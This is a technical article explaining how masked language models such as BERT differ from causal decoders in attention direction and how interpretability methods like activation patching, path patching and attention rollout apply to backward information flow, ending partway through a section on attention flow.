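# Masked language models and backward information flow in circuit analysis

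## Masked language models and the two directions of attention

A masked language model is a neural network that learns to predict words missing from a text, using the words on both sides of each gap. The best known is BERT, which Google introduced in 2018. GPT and most of the models behind today's chatbots are causal decoders, which learn to predict the next word using only the words before it. Both kinds of model use the transformer architecture. The main difference inside the network is that in a causal decoder, information can travel only from earlier words to later ones.

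That restriction matters to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out, component by component, how a trained network produces its output. Researchers developed most of its methods on causal decoders, where information moves only from earlier words to later ones. In a masked language model, information can also move from later words to earlier ones. Only experiments on trained models can show whether they depend on this backward flow.

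### How attention moves information

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token occupies a numbered position in the sequence. Every position has its own vector, a list of numbers that starts out encoding the token and its place. A stack of layers then updates these vectors. Each layer adds its output to the vector that was already there, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running sum the residual stream. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write the update as

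$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + f_i^{l}$$

Here $h_i^l$ is the residual stream at position $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^l$ is the output of attention, and $f_i^l$ is the output of a small feed-forward network. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step called layer normalization.) The feed-forward network processes each position separately. Attention is the only part of the layer that moves information between positions, so any backward flow must go through it.

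Attention consists of several heads working in parallel. From the residual stream at each position, a head computes a query, a key and a value. The match between the query at position $i$ and the key at position $j$ sets how much position $i$ takes from position $j$, and the value is the content it takes. In the formula that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, gave for the original transformer, written out here for one position:

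$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_k})}, \qquad \text{output}_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij}\, v_j$$

$d_k$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors, and dividing by its square root keeps the scores from growing too large. The weights $A_{ij}$ for a given $i$ add up to one. $W_O$ is a learned matrix that turns the weighted sum of values into a vector the head adds to the residual stream.

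Elhage and colleagues point out that this operation has two separable parts. The matrix $A$ determines which positions a head moves information from, and the value and output matrices determine what information it moves. A picture of attention weights therefore shows where a head reads, but not what it copied or whether any later layer used it.

A causal decoder adds the condition that position $j$ may inform position $i$ only if $j \le i$. Vaswani and colleagues set the score to minus infinity wherever $j > i$, which makes the weight exactly zero and prevents what they call "leftward information flow". A bidirectional model has no such condition. The table below shows both cases for a six-word sentence, taking each word as one token. Each cell has six digits, one for each word in order, and a 1 means that the word on the left of the row may read from that position.

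| Word being updated | Causal decoder | Bidirectional model |
|---|---|---|
| The | 1 0 0 0 0 0 | 1 1 1 1 1 1 |
| early | 1 1 0 0 0 0 | 1 1 1 1 1 1 |
| bird | 1 1 1 0 0 0 | 1 1 1 1 1 1 |
| catches | 1 1 1 1 0 0 | 1 1 1 1 1 1 |
| the | 1 1 1 1 1 0 | 1 1 1 1 1 1 |
| worm | 1 1 1 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 1 1 1 |

The causal decoder permits 21 of the 36 possible connections. The bidirectional model adds the other 15, which all carry information from a later word to an earlier one. Stacking more layers does not loosen the causal restriction. If position 2 can attend only to positions 1 and 2 in every layer, no information about "worm" can reach it.

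### Why the words have to be hidden

The causal condition also keeps a decoder's training task from being trivial. At each position the decoder predicts the next token, and it cannot read from the position that contains that token. Suppose a bidirectional model has to predict "early" at position 2 while the whole sentence is visible. Barring position 2 from attending to its own token would not hide the answer. In the first layer, "bird" can attend to "early" and add a copy to its residual stream, and in the second layer position 2 can attend to "bird" and retrieve that copy. A network trained this way could score perfectly by copying. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, describe the problem as each word being able to indirectly "see itself".

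Their remedy was to remove the word from the input, so that there is nothing to copy. If $S$ is the set of positions chosen for prediction and $\tilde{x}$ is the text after the replacements, training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i \in S} \log p(x_i \mid \tilde{x})$$

The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models*, by Xiao and Zhu (2026), uses the example "The [MASK] bird catches the [MASK]", where each mask token, [MASK], stands in for a hidden word. The loss has one term for "early" and one for "worm", and both depend on the same masked sentence. The model predicts the two words independently, although each is a strong clue to the other.

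BERT selects 15 percent of the tokens at random. It replaces 80 percent of those with mask tokens and 10 percent with other words chosen at random, and leaves the remaining 10 percent unchanged. In Devlin and colleagues' example, "my dog is hairy" usually becomes "my dog is [MASK]", sometimes becomes "my dog is apple", and sometimes does not change. In every case the model has to predict "hairy". A sequence of 512 tokens therefore yields about 77 predictions, with roughly 61 mask tokens and eight random words in the input.

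BERT is trained on this mixture because mask tokens never appear when people later adapt it to a task such as question answering, and a model that had only made predictions at mask tokens might do badly without them. The mixture also means the network has to maintain a usable representation of every token in its context, including the unmasked ones, because any visible word might be wrong or might be one it has to predict. In the 10 percent of cases where the word stays in place, the network can see the word it has to predict. Devlin and colleagues included these cases to bias the representation towards the word actually present.

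The smaller version of BERT is the same size as the first GPT, and "BERT: Pre-training of Deep Bidirectional Transformers for Language Understanding" describes the two as nearly identical in architecture apart from the attention mask. Their training also differed, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the mask. BERT learned from English Wikipedia as well as the book collection that GPT used, predicted hidden words rather than next words, and had a second training task (judging whether one passage follows another). Any of these could explain a difference between the insides of the two models.

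### Backward flow

Backward flow is the movement of information from a later position in the sequence to an earlier one. Hiding only the first of the two words in the textbook's sentence gives "The [MASK] bird catches the worm". The words up to "bird" allow "small", "blue" or many other adjectives, but the last word identifies the proverb and makes "early" the obvious choice. For a bidirectional model to use that clue, information about "worm" has to move from position 6 to position 2. It can move directly, if a head at position 2 attends to position 6, or in stages, such as from "worm" to "catches" in one layer and from "catches" to the gap in the next. A causal decoder can use "early" to predict "worm", but it cannot revise its prediction of "early" after reading "worm".

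"Backward" here refers only to the order of the text, not to backpropagation, the training procedure that sends error signals from a network's output towards its input. Backward flow does not create loops, because a position in one layer takes input only from the layer below. "Worm" in layer 3 can affect the gap in layer 4, and the gap can affect "worm" in layer 5, but nothing returns to layer 3. Information can move back and forth along the sentence, but each step goes up a layer, so a single pass through a twelve-layer model allows at most twelve steps.

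If a head at position 2 puts a large weight on position 6, some information is flowing backward, but it might be irrelevant to the answer. The head could be copying something that no later component uses, or something that the model also gets from "bird". To find out, an experimenter has to interfere with the transfer and see whether the prediction changes.

### Circuits and interventions

A circuit is the part of a network that accounts for one particular behaviour. Rai and colleagues define it as a subgraph of the model, where the nodes are components such as attention heads and the edges are the connections between them. Researchers often score a proposed circuit by its faithfulness, the share of the full model's performance that remains when only the circuit is left intact.

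Activation patching, which some papers call an interchange intervention, replaces an internal activation with its value from another input and measures how the output changes. It takes three runs. In Rai and colleagues' example, the clean run uses the prompt "The capital city of France is", which leads to "Paris", and the corrupt run swaps in Italy, which leads to "Rome". The third run repeats one of these with a single activation copied in from the other. Copying a corrupt activation into the clean run tests whether the component is necessary for "Paris", while copying a clean activation into the corrupt run tests whether the component is sufficient to restore "Paris", at least in part. A common measure is the difference between the model's scores for the two answers, which cancels out anything that raises both. A refinement called path patching changes the signal along a single connection,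 so that the change reaches only one chosen component.

Ablation removes a component's contribution to test whether a behaviour depends on it. Experimenters must choose a value to replace the component's output. Zero is the simplest choice, but the rest of the network may never have received a zero there during training, so performance can fall for reasons unrelated to the behaviour under study. The component's average output over many inputs is safer, but it can also be unnatural. For example, if the usual values lie on a circle, their mean falls inside the circle, where none of them lie. A third option, resampling, uses the component's output on a different real input. A reported drop after ablation is hard to interpret without knowing which replacement the experimenters used.

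The induction head, which completes repeated patterns, is the standard example of a circuit component. If A was followed by B earlier in the text and A appears again, the head raises the probability of B. Rai and colleagues illustrate this with a passage in which the name Dursley splits into "D", "urs" and "ley". When the text reaches "Mr D" for the second time, the model should continue with "urs". Elhage and colleagues worked out how small models do this with two heads in successive layers. A previous-token head in the first layer copies "D" into the residual stream at the position of "urs", where it becomes part of that position's key. In the second layer, the induction head at the new "D" has a query that matches this key, so it attends to "urs" and copies it into the prediction. Both transfers run forward, from an earlier position to a later one. The mechanism needs two layers because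 the second head uses the output of the first.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) gives a test for induction heads that works on any model. A head qualifies if, on a repeated sequence of random tokens, it attends to the token that followed the earlier copy of the current token and raises that token's score. Because the tokens are random, the model can't rely on knowing which words usually go together. *Induction in Both Directions* (Catruna and Radoi, 2026) describes small bidirectional models that do something similar, copying from later text as readily as from earlier text.

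### From filling gaps to writing text

Catruna and Radoi's networks were masked diffusion models, which use masked prediction to generate text. BERT is poorly suited to this, because it always trains with most of the sentence visible. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model called LLaDA in which the masking rate $t$ varies at random between 0 and 1. Each token becomes a mask with probability $t$, and the loss is

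$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{t} \sum_{i \in S} \log p(x_i \mid \tilde{x})\right]$$

where $S$ is now the set of masked positions. The factor $1/t$ makes up for the smaller number of predictions at low masking rates. With this weighting the loss is an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood of the text, so that minimizing it trains a proper generative model. BERT's fixed rate gives no such guarantee.

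To write a reply, LLaDA starts from the prompt followed by a row of mask tokens. It predicts all of them at once, keeps some of the predictions and masks the rest again, repeating this until no masks remain. For a reply of 100 tokens in four equal steps, the first pass would keep about 25 tokens and the second would bring the total to 50. In one common variant, the model keeps its most confident predictions. Using several passes partly fixes the independence problem in the textbook's example. If the first pass keeps "worm" and leaves the other gap masked, the second pass predicts "early" with "worm" already in the input. A later word can therefore influence an earlier one across passes as well as within a single pass.

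Models of this kind have become reasonably strong. In *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models*, Nie, Min and colleagues (2026) trained a successor, iLLaDA, on 12 trillion tokens with attention in both directions throughout. Before instruction tuning, it averaged 63.9 on eight benchmarks, compared with 63.3 for Qwen2.5 7B, a causal decoder from 2024. After tuning, it was well behind, at 67.1 compared with 77.1. Its developers attribute the gap largely to the reinforcement learning that Qwen2.5 received and iLLaDA did not.

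Not every text diffusion model uses masks. Google's open model DiffusionGemma refines blocks of 256 tokens in parallel, but it starts from random tokens instead of masks, according to Google's *DiffusionGemma the developer guide*. In *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*, Thakoor (2026) describes how fine-tuning adapted the existing Gemma 4 model, a causal decoder, to use context from both sides, and reports that the converted model can still generate text one token at a time with only a small loss of quality.

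## How circuit analysis changes when tokens can attend to later tokens

Suppose a transformer with three attention layers processes the six tokens of "The early bird catches the worm", and a researcher looking for a circuit wants to know how the word at one position affects the result at another. The attention mask determines how many paths information can take between the two positions.

### Counting the routes

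A single head has 21 pairs of positions available in the causal decoder and 36 in the bidirectional model, and over three layers these pairs link up into routes. Information that starts at position 2 and ends at position 5 takes one step per layer, with a stop at some position $p_1$ after the first layer and $p_2$ after the second. Remaining in place counts as a step, because the residual stream carries each vector up to the next layer. A causal decoder never allows a step to an earlier position, so the stops must satisfy

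$$2 \le p_1 \le p_2 \le 5$$

In the causal decoder, there are four choices for $p_2$ if $p_1$ is 2, three if it is 3, two if it is 4 and one if it is 5, which gives 10 routes. In the bidirectional model, each stop can be any of the six positions, so there are $6 \times 6 = 36$ routes. The causal decoder has no routes from position 5 to position 2, while the bidirectional model again has 36.

The gap grows quickly with depth. A bidirectional model with $n$ tokens and $L$ layers has $n^{L-1}$ routes between any two positions, while a causal decoder has $\binom{d+L-1}{d}$ routes to a position $d$ places later. With twelve layers, as in the smaller BERT, the same six tokens give 364 routes from position 2 to position 5 in a causal decoder and about 363 million in a bidirectional model. A trained model may use only a few of these routes, but the researcher does not know in advance which ones.

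Of the 36 three-layer routes from position 2 to position 5, 10 have no backward step and 26 have at least one, such as the route from 2 to 6, back to 4, and on to 5. So in a bidirectional model, even the influence of an earlier word on a later one can depend on backward flow. Every route from position 5 to position 2 includes at least one backward step.

### What happens when one word changes

Patching experiments compare two inputs that differ slightly. Suppose they differ only at position 5, where "the" becomes "no". The table lists the positions whose residual streams can differ between the two runs.

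| Depth | Causal decoder | Bidirectional model |
|---|---|---|
| Input embeddings | 5 | 5 |
| After layer 1 | 5, 6 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| After layer 2 | 5, 6 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| After layer 3 | 5, 6 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |

The two runs differ in 7 of the 24 vectors in the causal decoder and 19 of the 24 in the bidirectional model. In the causal decoder, positions 1 to 4 stay identical at every layer. Patching one of them replaces a vector with a copy of itself, so the researcher can leave them out of the search. If a patch there changes the output, the experiment has a bug. A bidirectional model has no unaffected prefix after the first layer.

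A successful patch is also harder to interpret. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that a component in a late layer has already received clean input from all the layers below it, so patching it can restore the right answer even when the important step happened earlier. In a causal decoder, that input can come only from the same position or earlier ones, so the vector for "bird" can contain information only about "The early bird". In a bidirectional model, the same vector may contain information about every word in the sentence after a single layer. If patching it restores the answer, the word "bird" itself might be irrelevant, and its position might just be passing along information from later words.

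The changes may still be small at many positions. Swapping "the" for "no" might barely affect position 1, and a sweep over all positions might find only one or two that matter. But a bidirectional model has no causal mask to guarantee that positions before the swapped token stay the same, so the researcher has to measure the effect there too.

### Choosing the contrasting input

Patching finds only components that respond to the difference between the two inputs. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, patching activations from "The Louvre is in" into a run on "The Colosseum is in" locates the parts of the model that handle the landmark, while patching from an Italian translation locates the parts that handle the language.

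To study backward flow, the changed word should come after the mask. "The [MASK] bird catches the worm" calls for "early", and "The [MASK] bird catches no worm" might call for "late" (a researcher would need to check that the model agrees before patching anything). The measure is the difference between the model's scores for the two words at position 2:

$$\Delta = \text{score}(\text{early}) - \text{score}(\text{late})$$

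The inputs differ only at position 5, so if $\Delta$ changes, information must have moved from position 5 to position 2, which takes at least one backward step. Swapping the word is therefore enough to show that backward flow affects the prediction, but the internal experiments are needed to find which components carry it. If the changed word came before the mask, a change in $\Delta$ would not show whether information had moved backward, because it could have reached the mask through forward steps alone or by a route that included backward steps.

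The mask has to stay in the same place in both inputs. If the contrasting input were "The early bird catches the [MASK]", a patch at position 2 would insert the representation of the visible word "early" where the model is supposed to predict it. The score for "early" would probably rise, but only because the experimenter had supplied the answer. A patch at position 3 could also leak the answer, since the first layer could have copied "early" into the representation of "bird". Adding a second mask to one input causes a different problem by removing evidence that the model might be using to fill the first.

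The two inputs also need the same number of tokens. Replacing a one-token word with a two-token word shifts every later token by one position. In a causal decoder this affects only the later positions, but in a bidirectional model it can affect every position.

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow changes for exploring and a wider range of prompts for confirming a circuit. To confirm it, the researcher corrupts everything outside the proposed circuit and checks that the behavior remains. For a masked language model, the prompts should include masks at different positions, even though the mask stays in the same position within each pair of original and corrupted prompts. Otherwise, the circuit might work only when the mask is the second word of a short sentence.

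### Where the prediction appears

A causal decoder predicts "worm" at position 5, one place before the word. The residual stream there starts as a representation of "the" and must become a prediction of the next word. A masked language model predicts "early" at position 2, where the word is missing. That residual stream starts with only the mask token and its position, so anything it later contains about the sentence must have arrived through attention. This makes the masked position convenient to trace from the first layer to the last. However, a head there has to form its query without a word to start from, a problem that Catruna and Radoi took up in 2026.

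Researchers can also try to read a prediction from the middle layers. The simplest way is to pass a middle-layer vector to the model's output stage as if it were the final vector. In *Jump to Conclusions*, Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023) compared this with fitting a matrix for each layer that maps its vectors to the corresponding final vectors. They used 9,000 Wikipedia sentences for training and 3,000 for validation. They tested a 48-layer GPT-2 at random positions, and a 24-layer BERT at random positions that they had first masked.

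In GPT-2's early layers, the top word from the learned translation matched the model's final top word 28 to 45 percent of the time. In BERT, it matched more than 25 percent of the time from layer 3 onward. Decoding the layers directly, without the translation, produced far fewer matches, and almost none in BERT's first ten layers. So in both models, the information needed to predict the final top word was often present well before the last layer, but in BERT the output stage could not decode it directly.

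One of their BERT examples has the mask in the middle: "on your next view you will be asked to [MASK] continue reading". At layer 4, the top guesses from the learned translation include "be", "go", "help" and "have", which fit after "asked to" but not before "continue". The final layer gives "please", "simply", "also", "again" and "immediately", which fit the words on both sides. The words after the gap seem to have had their effect somewhere after layer 4. However, this is a single sentence, and the early guesses could also reflect a translation matrix that favors common verbs when its input contains little useful information. Reading out a prediction also doesn't show where the information in it came from.

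### Testing for backward flow

A large attention weight from position 2 to position 5 is the weakest of the common kinds of evidence, because the prediction may not depend on what the head copies. *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of ways to explain language models, warns that different patterns of attention weights can lead to similar outputs. The weights also need a baseline, because even a head that spread its attention evenly over the six tokens would put 15/36 of it, about 42 percent, on later positions. At position 2 the figure would be two thirds, because four of the six tokens come later. Attention rollout, which combines weights across layers, and value zeroing, which removes the content a token passes on, try to improve on the raw weights.

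Blocking is an actual intervention. The experimenter sets the scores for all later positions to minus infinity, as a causal decoder does, and measures how much worse the predictions become. A drop shows that the trained model depends on those connections in some way. But the attention weights at each position still have to add up to one, so blocking some of them increases the rest. Suppose a head at position 2 gives a weight of 0.5 to position 5 and 0.1 to each of the others. With the later positions blocked, positions 1 and 2 go from 0.1 each to 0.5 each. The model loses the backward flow, and it also receives five times the usual amount from everywhere else, which it may never have experienced in training. Some of the damage could come from that. (Comparing decoders with versions retrained to use both directions avoids this problem, since each model has learned to work with its own mask.)

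A full block also removes 26 of the 36 routes from position 2 to position 5, so it interferes with some forward influences. A narrower block that only stops position 2 from attending to position 5, in every head and every layer, leaves 24 of the 36 routes from 5 to 2 open through other positions. The model might therefore still be using token 5 even if the prediction doesn't change.

Position-by-position patching leaves the connections in place and changes what they carry. Suppose the model solves the "no worm" sentence with a relay, in which a head at "catches" (position 4) picks up "no" (position 5) in layer 2, and a head at the mask (position 2) picks it up from "catches" in layer 3. The experimenter runs the sentence with "the" in place of "no" and copies in vectors from the "no" run, one at a time. At the input and after layer 1, only the patch at position 5 moves the prediction towards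 "late". After layer 2, only the patch at position 4 does, and after layer 3, only the patch at position 2. The experimenter can therefore see where the information was after each layer.

Real results are rarely so clear, partly because models contain backup components. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work in which these made up for about 70 percent of a lost contribution, and they show how tests of necessity and sufficiency can disagree as a result. If the model needs two signals together, breaking either one ruins the answer, but restoring only one doesn't help. If either signal is enough, restoring one works, but breaking one has no effect. A bidirectional model can easily have this kind of redundancy because it has so many routes between positions, so a null result from disabling one backward head is weak evidence that the backward flow is unimportant.

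Patching by position also cannot separate a direct effect from an indirect one. In the relay, the head at "catches" might pass "no" straight to the head at the mask, or a third head might come between them. Path patching, which *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) introduced in a study of GPT-2, tests a single connection from a sender to a receiver:

1. Run the model on both inputs and save the activations.
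2. Run the original input again, giving the sender its output from the other input. Hold every other attention head at its original output, let the feed-forward networks and normalization recompute, and record the input that the receiver would get.
3. Run the original input once more, replace only the receiver's input with the recorded one, and measure the change in $\Delta$.

With the other heads held fixed, the sender's change stays at the position where the sender wrote it until the receiver reads it, so the method can isolate one backward step. But the experimenter has to specify the receiver more narrowly than in a causal decoder, where only positions 4, 5 and 6 can read what the sender wrote at position 4. In a bidirectional model all six positions can read it, so a test of the step from 4 to 2 has to change the receiving head's input only for the query at position 2. The experimenter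 can also patch the head's keys and values separately to see whether the later word changed where the head attended or what it copied.

Some methods called path patching omit the freezing step. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) lets the other components respond, and notes that its scores do not establish direct communication between two heads. In a bidirectional model, the other components could carry the signal through any position in the sentence.

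Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method from single connections to whole sets of paths. The researcher names the paths that supposedly matter, feeds a contrasting input through all the others, and measures how far the output moves. Their score is

$$\text{proportion explained} = 1 - \frac{\text{average change with only the unnamed paths altered}}{\text{average change with all paths altered}}$$

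They tested Elhage and colleagues' two-head explanation of the induction mechanism this way in a two-layer causal decoder. The initial version explained 28.2 percent of the effect. Adding paths in which first-layer heads process the relevant tokens raised this to 48.6 percent. So even for the best-understood circuit in a very small decoder, the expanded explanation still accounted for less than half of the effect at that stage.

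A bidirectional model has more paths to sort through. In each of the three layers, a path can move between positions through any of the $H$ heads, or stay in place by going through any head or skipping attention. Leaving out the feed-forward networks, there are $36H^3 + 18H^2 + 3H$ paths from position 5 to position 2 in the bidirectional model and $10H^3 + 12H^2 + 3H$ from position 2 to position 5 in the causal decoder. With 12 heads per layer, that is 64,836 paths in the bidirectional model and 19,044 in the causal decoder.

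Researchers don't test all of these one by one. Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with whole residual-stream vectors, then moving to individual heads, and using path patching last. *APP* (2025) describes the circuits that automated searches find as often noisy and likely to leave out components that push against the right answer. Path patching is the strongest of these tests for a specific backward step, but as with all patching, its results apply only to the kinds of input the researcher chose.

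### Whether circuit methods need a causal decoder

Palikhe and colleagues call mechanistic interpretability "particularly well-suited for decoder-only LMs". They reason that causal attention creates a structured flow from left to right, so researchers can trace how earlier tokens influence later predictions. Both mechanistic methods in their overview are for decoders. For models like BERT, they list other approaches, such as training small classifiers on the internal vectors.

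Causal attention makes circuit analysis easier because changing a token doesn't affect earlier positions, and information has fewer routes through the model. The survey also describes Progressive Inference, a method that relies on a decoder's output at each position depending only on the tokens up to that point. A single pass over six tokens gives a prediction for each of the six prefixes, while a bidirectional model would need a separate pass for each one.

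The methods do not require these conveniences, however. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues define path patching for any function that can be drawn as a directed acyclic graph, a network of arrows that never lead back to their starting point. Bidirectional attention fits that description because information that moves between tokens, in either direction, also moves up a layer. Patching depends on the order of the layers, which is the same in both kinds of model, so the experimenter can still replace a value at one node and recompute everything above it.

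This reply shows that the experiments are well defined for bidirectional models, but not that they will produce small, readable circuits. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues ran their experiments only on causal decoders. The survey's list may also reflect where researchers have chosen to work as much as where the methods can succeed.

### Tool support

The software has also favored decoders. TransformerLens, a widely used library for this research, is still presented as a tool for "GPT-2 Style language models". It has included a separate class for BERT, HookedEncoder, for some time, but in January 2025 its source code still displayed a warning that BERT support was experimental and not yet proven on real research tasks (TransformerLens, 2025).

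The same warning also covers layer normalization, which is unrelated to the direction of attention. BERT applies it after each attention and feed-forward component, which rescales the residual stream, so the stream is no longer a plain running sum. TransformerLens normally simplifies GPT-style models by folding part of the normalization into neighboring weights, but the last normalization in each BERT layer does not allow this. BERT's normalization may also be one reason why Yom Din and colleagues could read so little directly from its early layers. If a researcher finds BERT harder to analyze than GPT-2, backward flow may not be the only cause.

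HookedEncoder's mask setting is not enough for the blocking test either, because it hides a chosen token from every position at once, as padding requires. To stop position 2 from attending to position 5 while still letting position 6 attend to it, the experimenter has to edit the attention scores directly.

Earlier versions of TransformerLens reimplemented each architecture, whereas version 3.0 wraps the original Hugging Face code and attaches its measuring points through an adapter (Larson, 2026, *TransformerLens 3.0*). The April 2026 release covered 48 architectures, with the same functions for saving and replacing activations in all of them. BERT has an adapter, but it was the only text model of its type on the May 2026 list of supported architectures (TransformerLens, *transformer_lens.model_bridge.supported_architectures package*). RoBERTa and ModernBERT, two successors to BERT, were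 missing, as were the ESM protein models and LLaDA. Researchers who study those models have to write an adapter or attach their own hooks.

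## 2019 to 2024: tracing information flow in BERT

Researchers began analyzing BERT's internals within a year of its release, when there was little software for patching. They started with attention weights, then developed other measures when it turned out that the weights did not reliably show what the model used. Most of them wanted to know what BERT had learned about grammar. Few asked which way information moved, but several of their results are relevant to that question.

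### Where BERT's heads attend

Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, examined all 144 attention heads in the smaller BERT, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. They ran 1,000 Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens through the model, without hiding any words, and recorded where each head attended. Four heads, in layers 2, 4, 7 and 8, gave more than half of their attention on average to the previous token. Five heads, two in layer 2 and one each in layers 1, 3 and 6, gave more than half to the next token. If a head spread its attention evenly over 128 tokens, each would get less than 1 percent. The five next-token heads are a clear sign that BERT reads from later positions, which a causal decoder cannot do.

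Much of the remaining attention went to tokens that carry no text. BERT's input begins with a classification token and has a separator token after each of its two passages. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of all attention went to the separators, which would get about 1/64 between them if attention were even. Heads at the separators put over 90 percent of their attention on the separators themselves, which is evidence against the idea that separators collect a summary of the passage for other positions to read. Clark and colleagues suggest that a head attends to separators when its function doesn't apply, since its weights have to add up to one. For example, one head in layer 8 links direct objects to their verbs, and at words that are not nouns it mostly attends to a separator. From layer 5 onward, small changes in the attention to separators also had very little effect on BERT's predictions.

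One of the separators is the last token in the input, so attention to it from any other position counts as attention to a later position. A simple tally of "backward" attention in BERT's middle layers would therefore mostly count attention from heads that are doing nothing.

Clark and colleagues then tested the heads on grammar. In a dependency analysis, every word except one depends on another word, its governor. In "the early bird catches the worm", the first "the" depends on "bird", and "bird" depends on "catches". Using *Wall Street Journal* articles annotated with dependencies, they measured how often a head attended most to the correct word. Their baseline always picked the word at a fixed distance, such as the next word, using the distance that worked best for each grammatical relation.

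No head did well on grammar as a whole. The best found 34.5 percent of governors, compared with 26.3 percent for always choosing the next word. But some heads were very accurate on single relations. In the table, "8-11" means head 11 in layer 8. The last column follows from word order. For example, when "the" attends to a later noun, information moves backward, from the noun to "the".

| Which word attends to which | Head | Accuracy (%) | Baseline (%) | Usual flow |
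|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner to its noun | 8-11 | 94.3 | 51.7 | Backward |
| Passive auxiliary to main verb | 4-10 | 82.5 | 40.5 | Backward |
| Other auxiliary to main verb | 4-10 | 81.1 | 71.5 | Backward |
| Possessive to the noun possessed | 7-6 | 80.5 | 47.7 | Backward |
| Preposition to its object | 9-6 | 76.3 | 34.6 | Backward |
| Adjective to its noun | 4-10 | 75.6 | 68.3 | Backward |
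| Noun modifier to main noun | 4-10 | 70.4 | 70.2 | Backward |
| Subject to verb | 8-2 | 58.5 | 45.5 | Backward |
| Clause marker to the clause's verb | 8-2 | 50.7 | 14.5 | Backward |
| Adverb to the word it modifies | 7-6 | 48.8 | 40.2 | Backward |
| Particle to its verb | 6-7 | 99.1 | 91.4 | Forward |
| Direct object to verb | 8-10 | 86.8 | 40.0 | Forward |
| Preposition to its governor | 7-4 | 66.7 | 61.8 | Forward |
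| Verb of a complement clause to its governor | 8-1 | 48.8 | 12.4 | Forward |

Ten of the fourteen relations usually run backward, judging by the baseline's best distance for each. For noun modifiers, the head barely beats the baseline and might do little more than attend to the next word. That is much less likely for determiners or for prepositions and their objects.

The count also reflects English word order. In all but one of these relations, the dependent word attends to its governor, and English puts determiners, adjectives and subjects before the words that govern them. A causal decoder could capture the same relations only with attention in the opposite direction, from the noun to "the". BERT's heads did link repeated mentions of the same person or thing in the forward direction. For mentions that referred back to an earlier mention, head 5-4 picked a correct earlier mention 65 percent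 of the time, compared with 52 percent for word matching and 69 percent for hand-written rules.

Because the input had no masks, all of these maps describe how BERT processes intact text, which might differ from how it fills a gap. (Later researchers found that grammatical heads like these appear quite suddenly during training.)

### Why an attention map does not establish use

Clark and colleagues said they wanted to find out what BERT had learned, not to explain its predictions. Many others treated attention weights as explanations, and Jain and Wallace (2019) tested this practice in *Attention is not Explanation*. They used an older kind of network that reads a text word by word in both directions and then applies a single layer of attention. In one negative film review, the network gave the word "waste" a large weight, but they found a different set of weights that favored "was" and gave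 practically the same prediction. Shuffling the weights at random changed the output by a median of only 0.006.

On a large collection of film reviews, the rank correlation between the attention weights and a gradient-based measure of each word's importance averaged about 0.37, compared with about 0.65 in a simpler network that did not mix the words before the attention layer. That difference suggests why attention can mislead. Once a network has mixed the words, the vector at "was" may contain information about "waste", so the weight on that position no longer applies only to the word "was". Jain and Wallace did not test BERT, but BERT mixes words in every layer, so the same problem should affect it from the second layer onward.

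Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had searched for alternative weights separately for each example, which does not show that a trained model could produce such weights consistently. They defended attention weights as a possible explanation, but a researcher would still need other evidence that a model depends on what a particular head copies.

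### Attention rollout and attention flow

If the trouble is that vectors in higher layers contain a mixture of words, one remedy is to trace the mixture back to the input. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways to do this with attention weights alone. Both begin by averaging the weights over the heads in each layer, giving a matrix $W_l$ for layer $l$. To allow for the residual stream, they average this matrix with the identity matrix $I$:

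$$A_l = \tfrac{1}{2} W_l + \tfrac{1}{2} I$$

Attention rollout treats each entry as the proportion of information that one position takes from another. It multiplies the proportions along each path and adds up the paths, which is the same as multiplying the matrices:

$$R = A_L A_{L-1} \cdots A_1$$

Suppose a two-layer model reads "[MASK] catch worms", where the hidden word is "birds". In layer 1, "catch" attends mostly to "worms", and in layer 2 the mask attends mostly to "catch". The weights below are invented, and each cell lists them in the order [MASK], "catch", "worms".

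| Layer and reading position | Attention weights | After averaging with the identity |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, [MASK] | 0.8, 0.2, 0 | 0.9, 0.1, 0 |
| Layer 1, "catch" | 0, 0.2, 0.8 | 0, 0.6, 0.4 |
| Layer 2, [MASK] | 0.2, 0.8, 0 | 0.6, 0.4, 0 |

The mask never attends to "worms" directly, but it takes 0.4 from "catch", which has already taken 0.4 from "worms". Rollout therefore gives "worms" a score of $0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.16$. The score for "catch" is $0.6 \times 0.1 + 0.4 \times 0.6 = 0.30$, and the mask's own position gets $0.6 \times 0.9 = 0.54$.

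Attention flow treats the same numbers as the capacities of pipes. The score for an input word is the largest amount that could flow between it and the final position:

$$F_{ij} = \max_f \sum_u f_{iu} \quad \text{subject to} \quad 0 \le f_{uv} \le A_{uv}$$

Here $i$ is the final position, $j$ is the input word and $f_{uv}$ is the amount in the pipe between $u$ and $v$. At every point in between, the amount leaving must equal the amount arriving. The narrowest pipe limits each path, so "worms" gets 0.4. "Catch" gets 0.1 through the mask's position and 0.4 through its own, for a total of 0.5, and the mask gets 0.6. These scores do not add up to one because the method calculates each separately.

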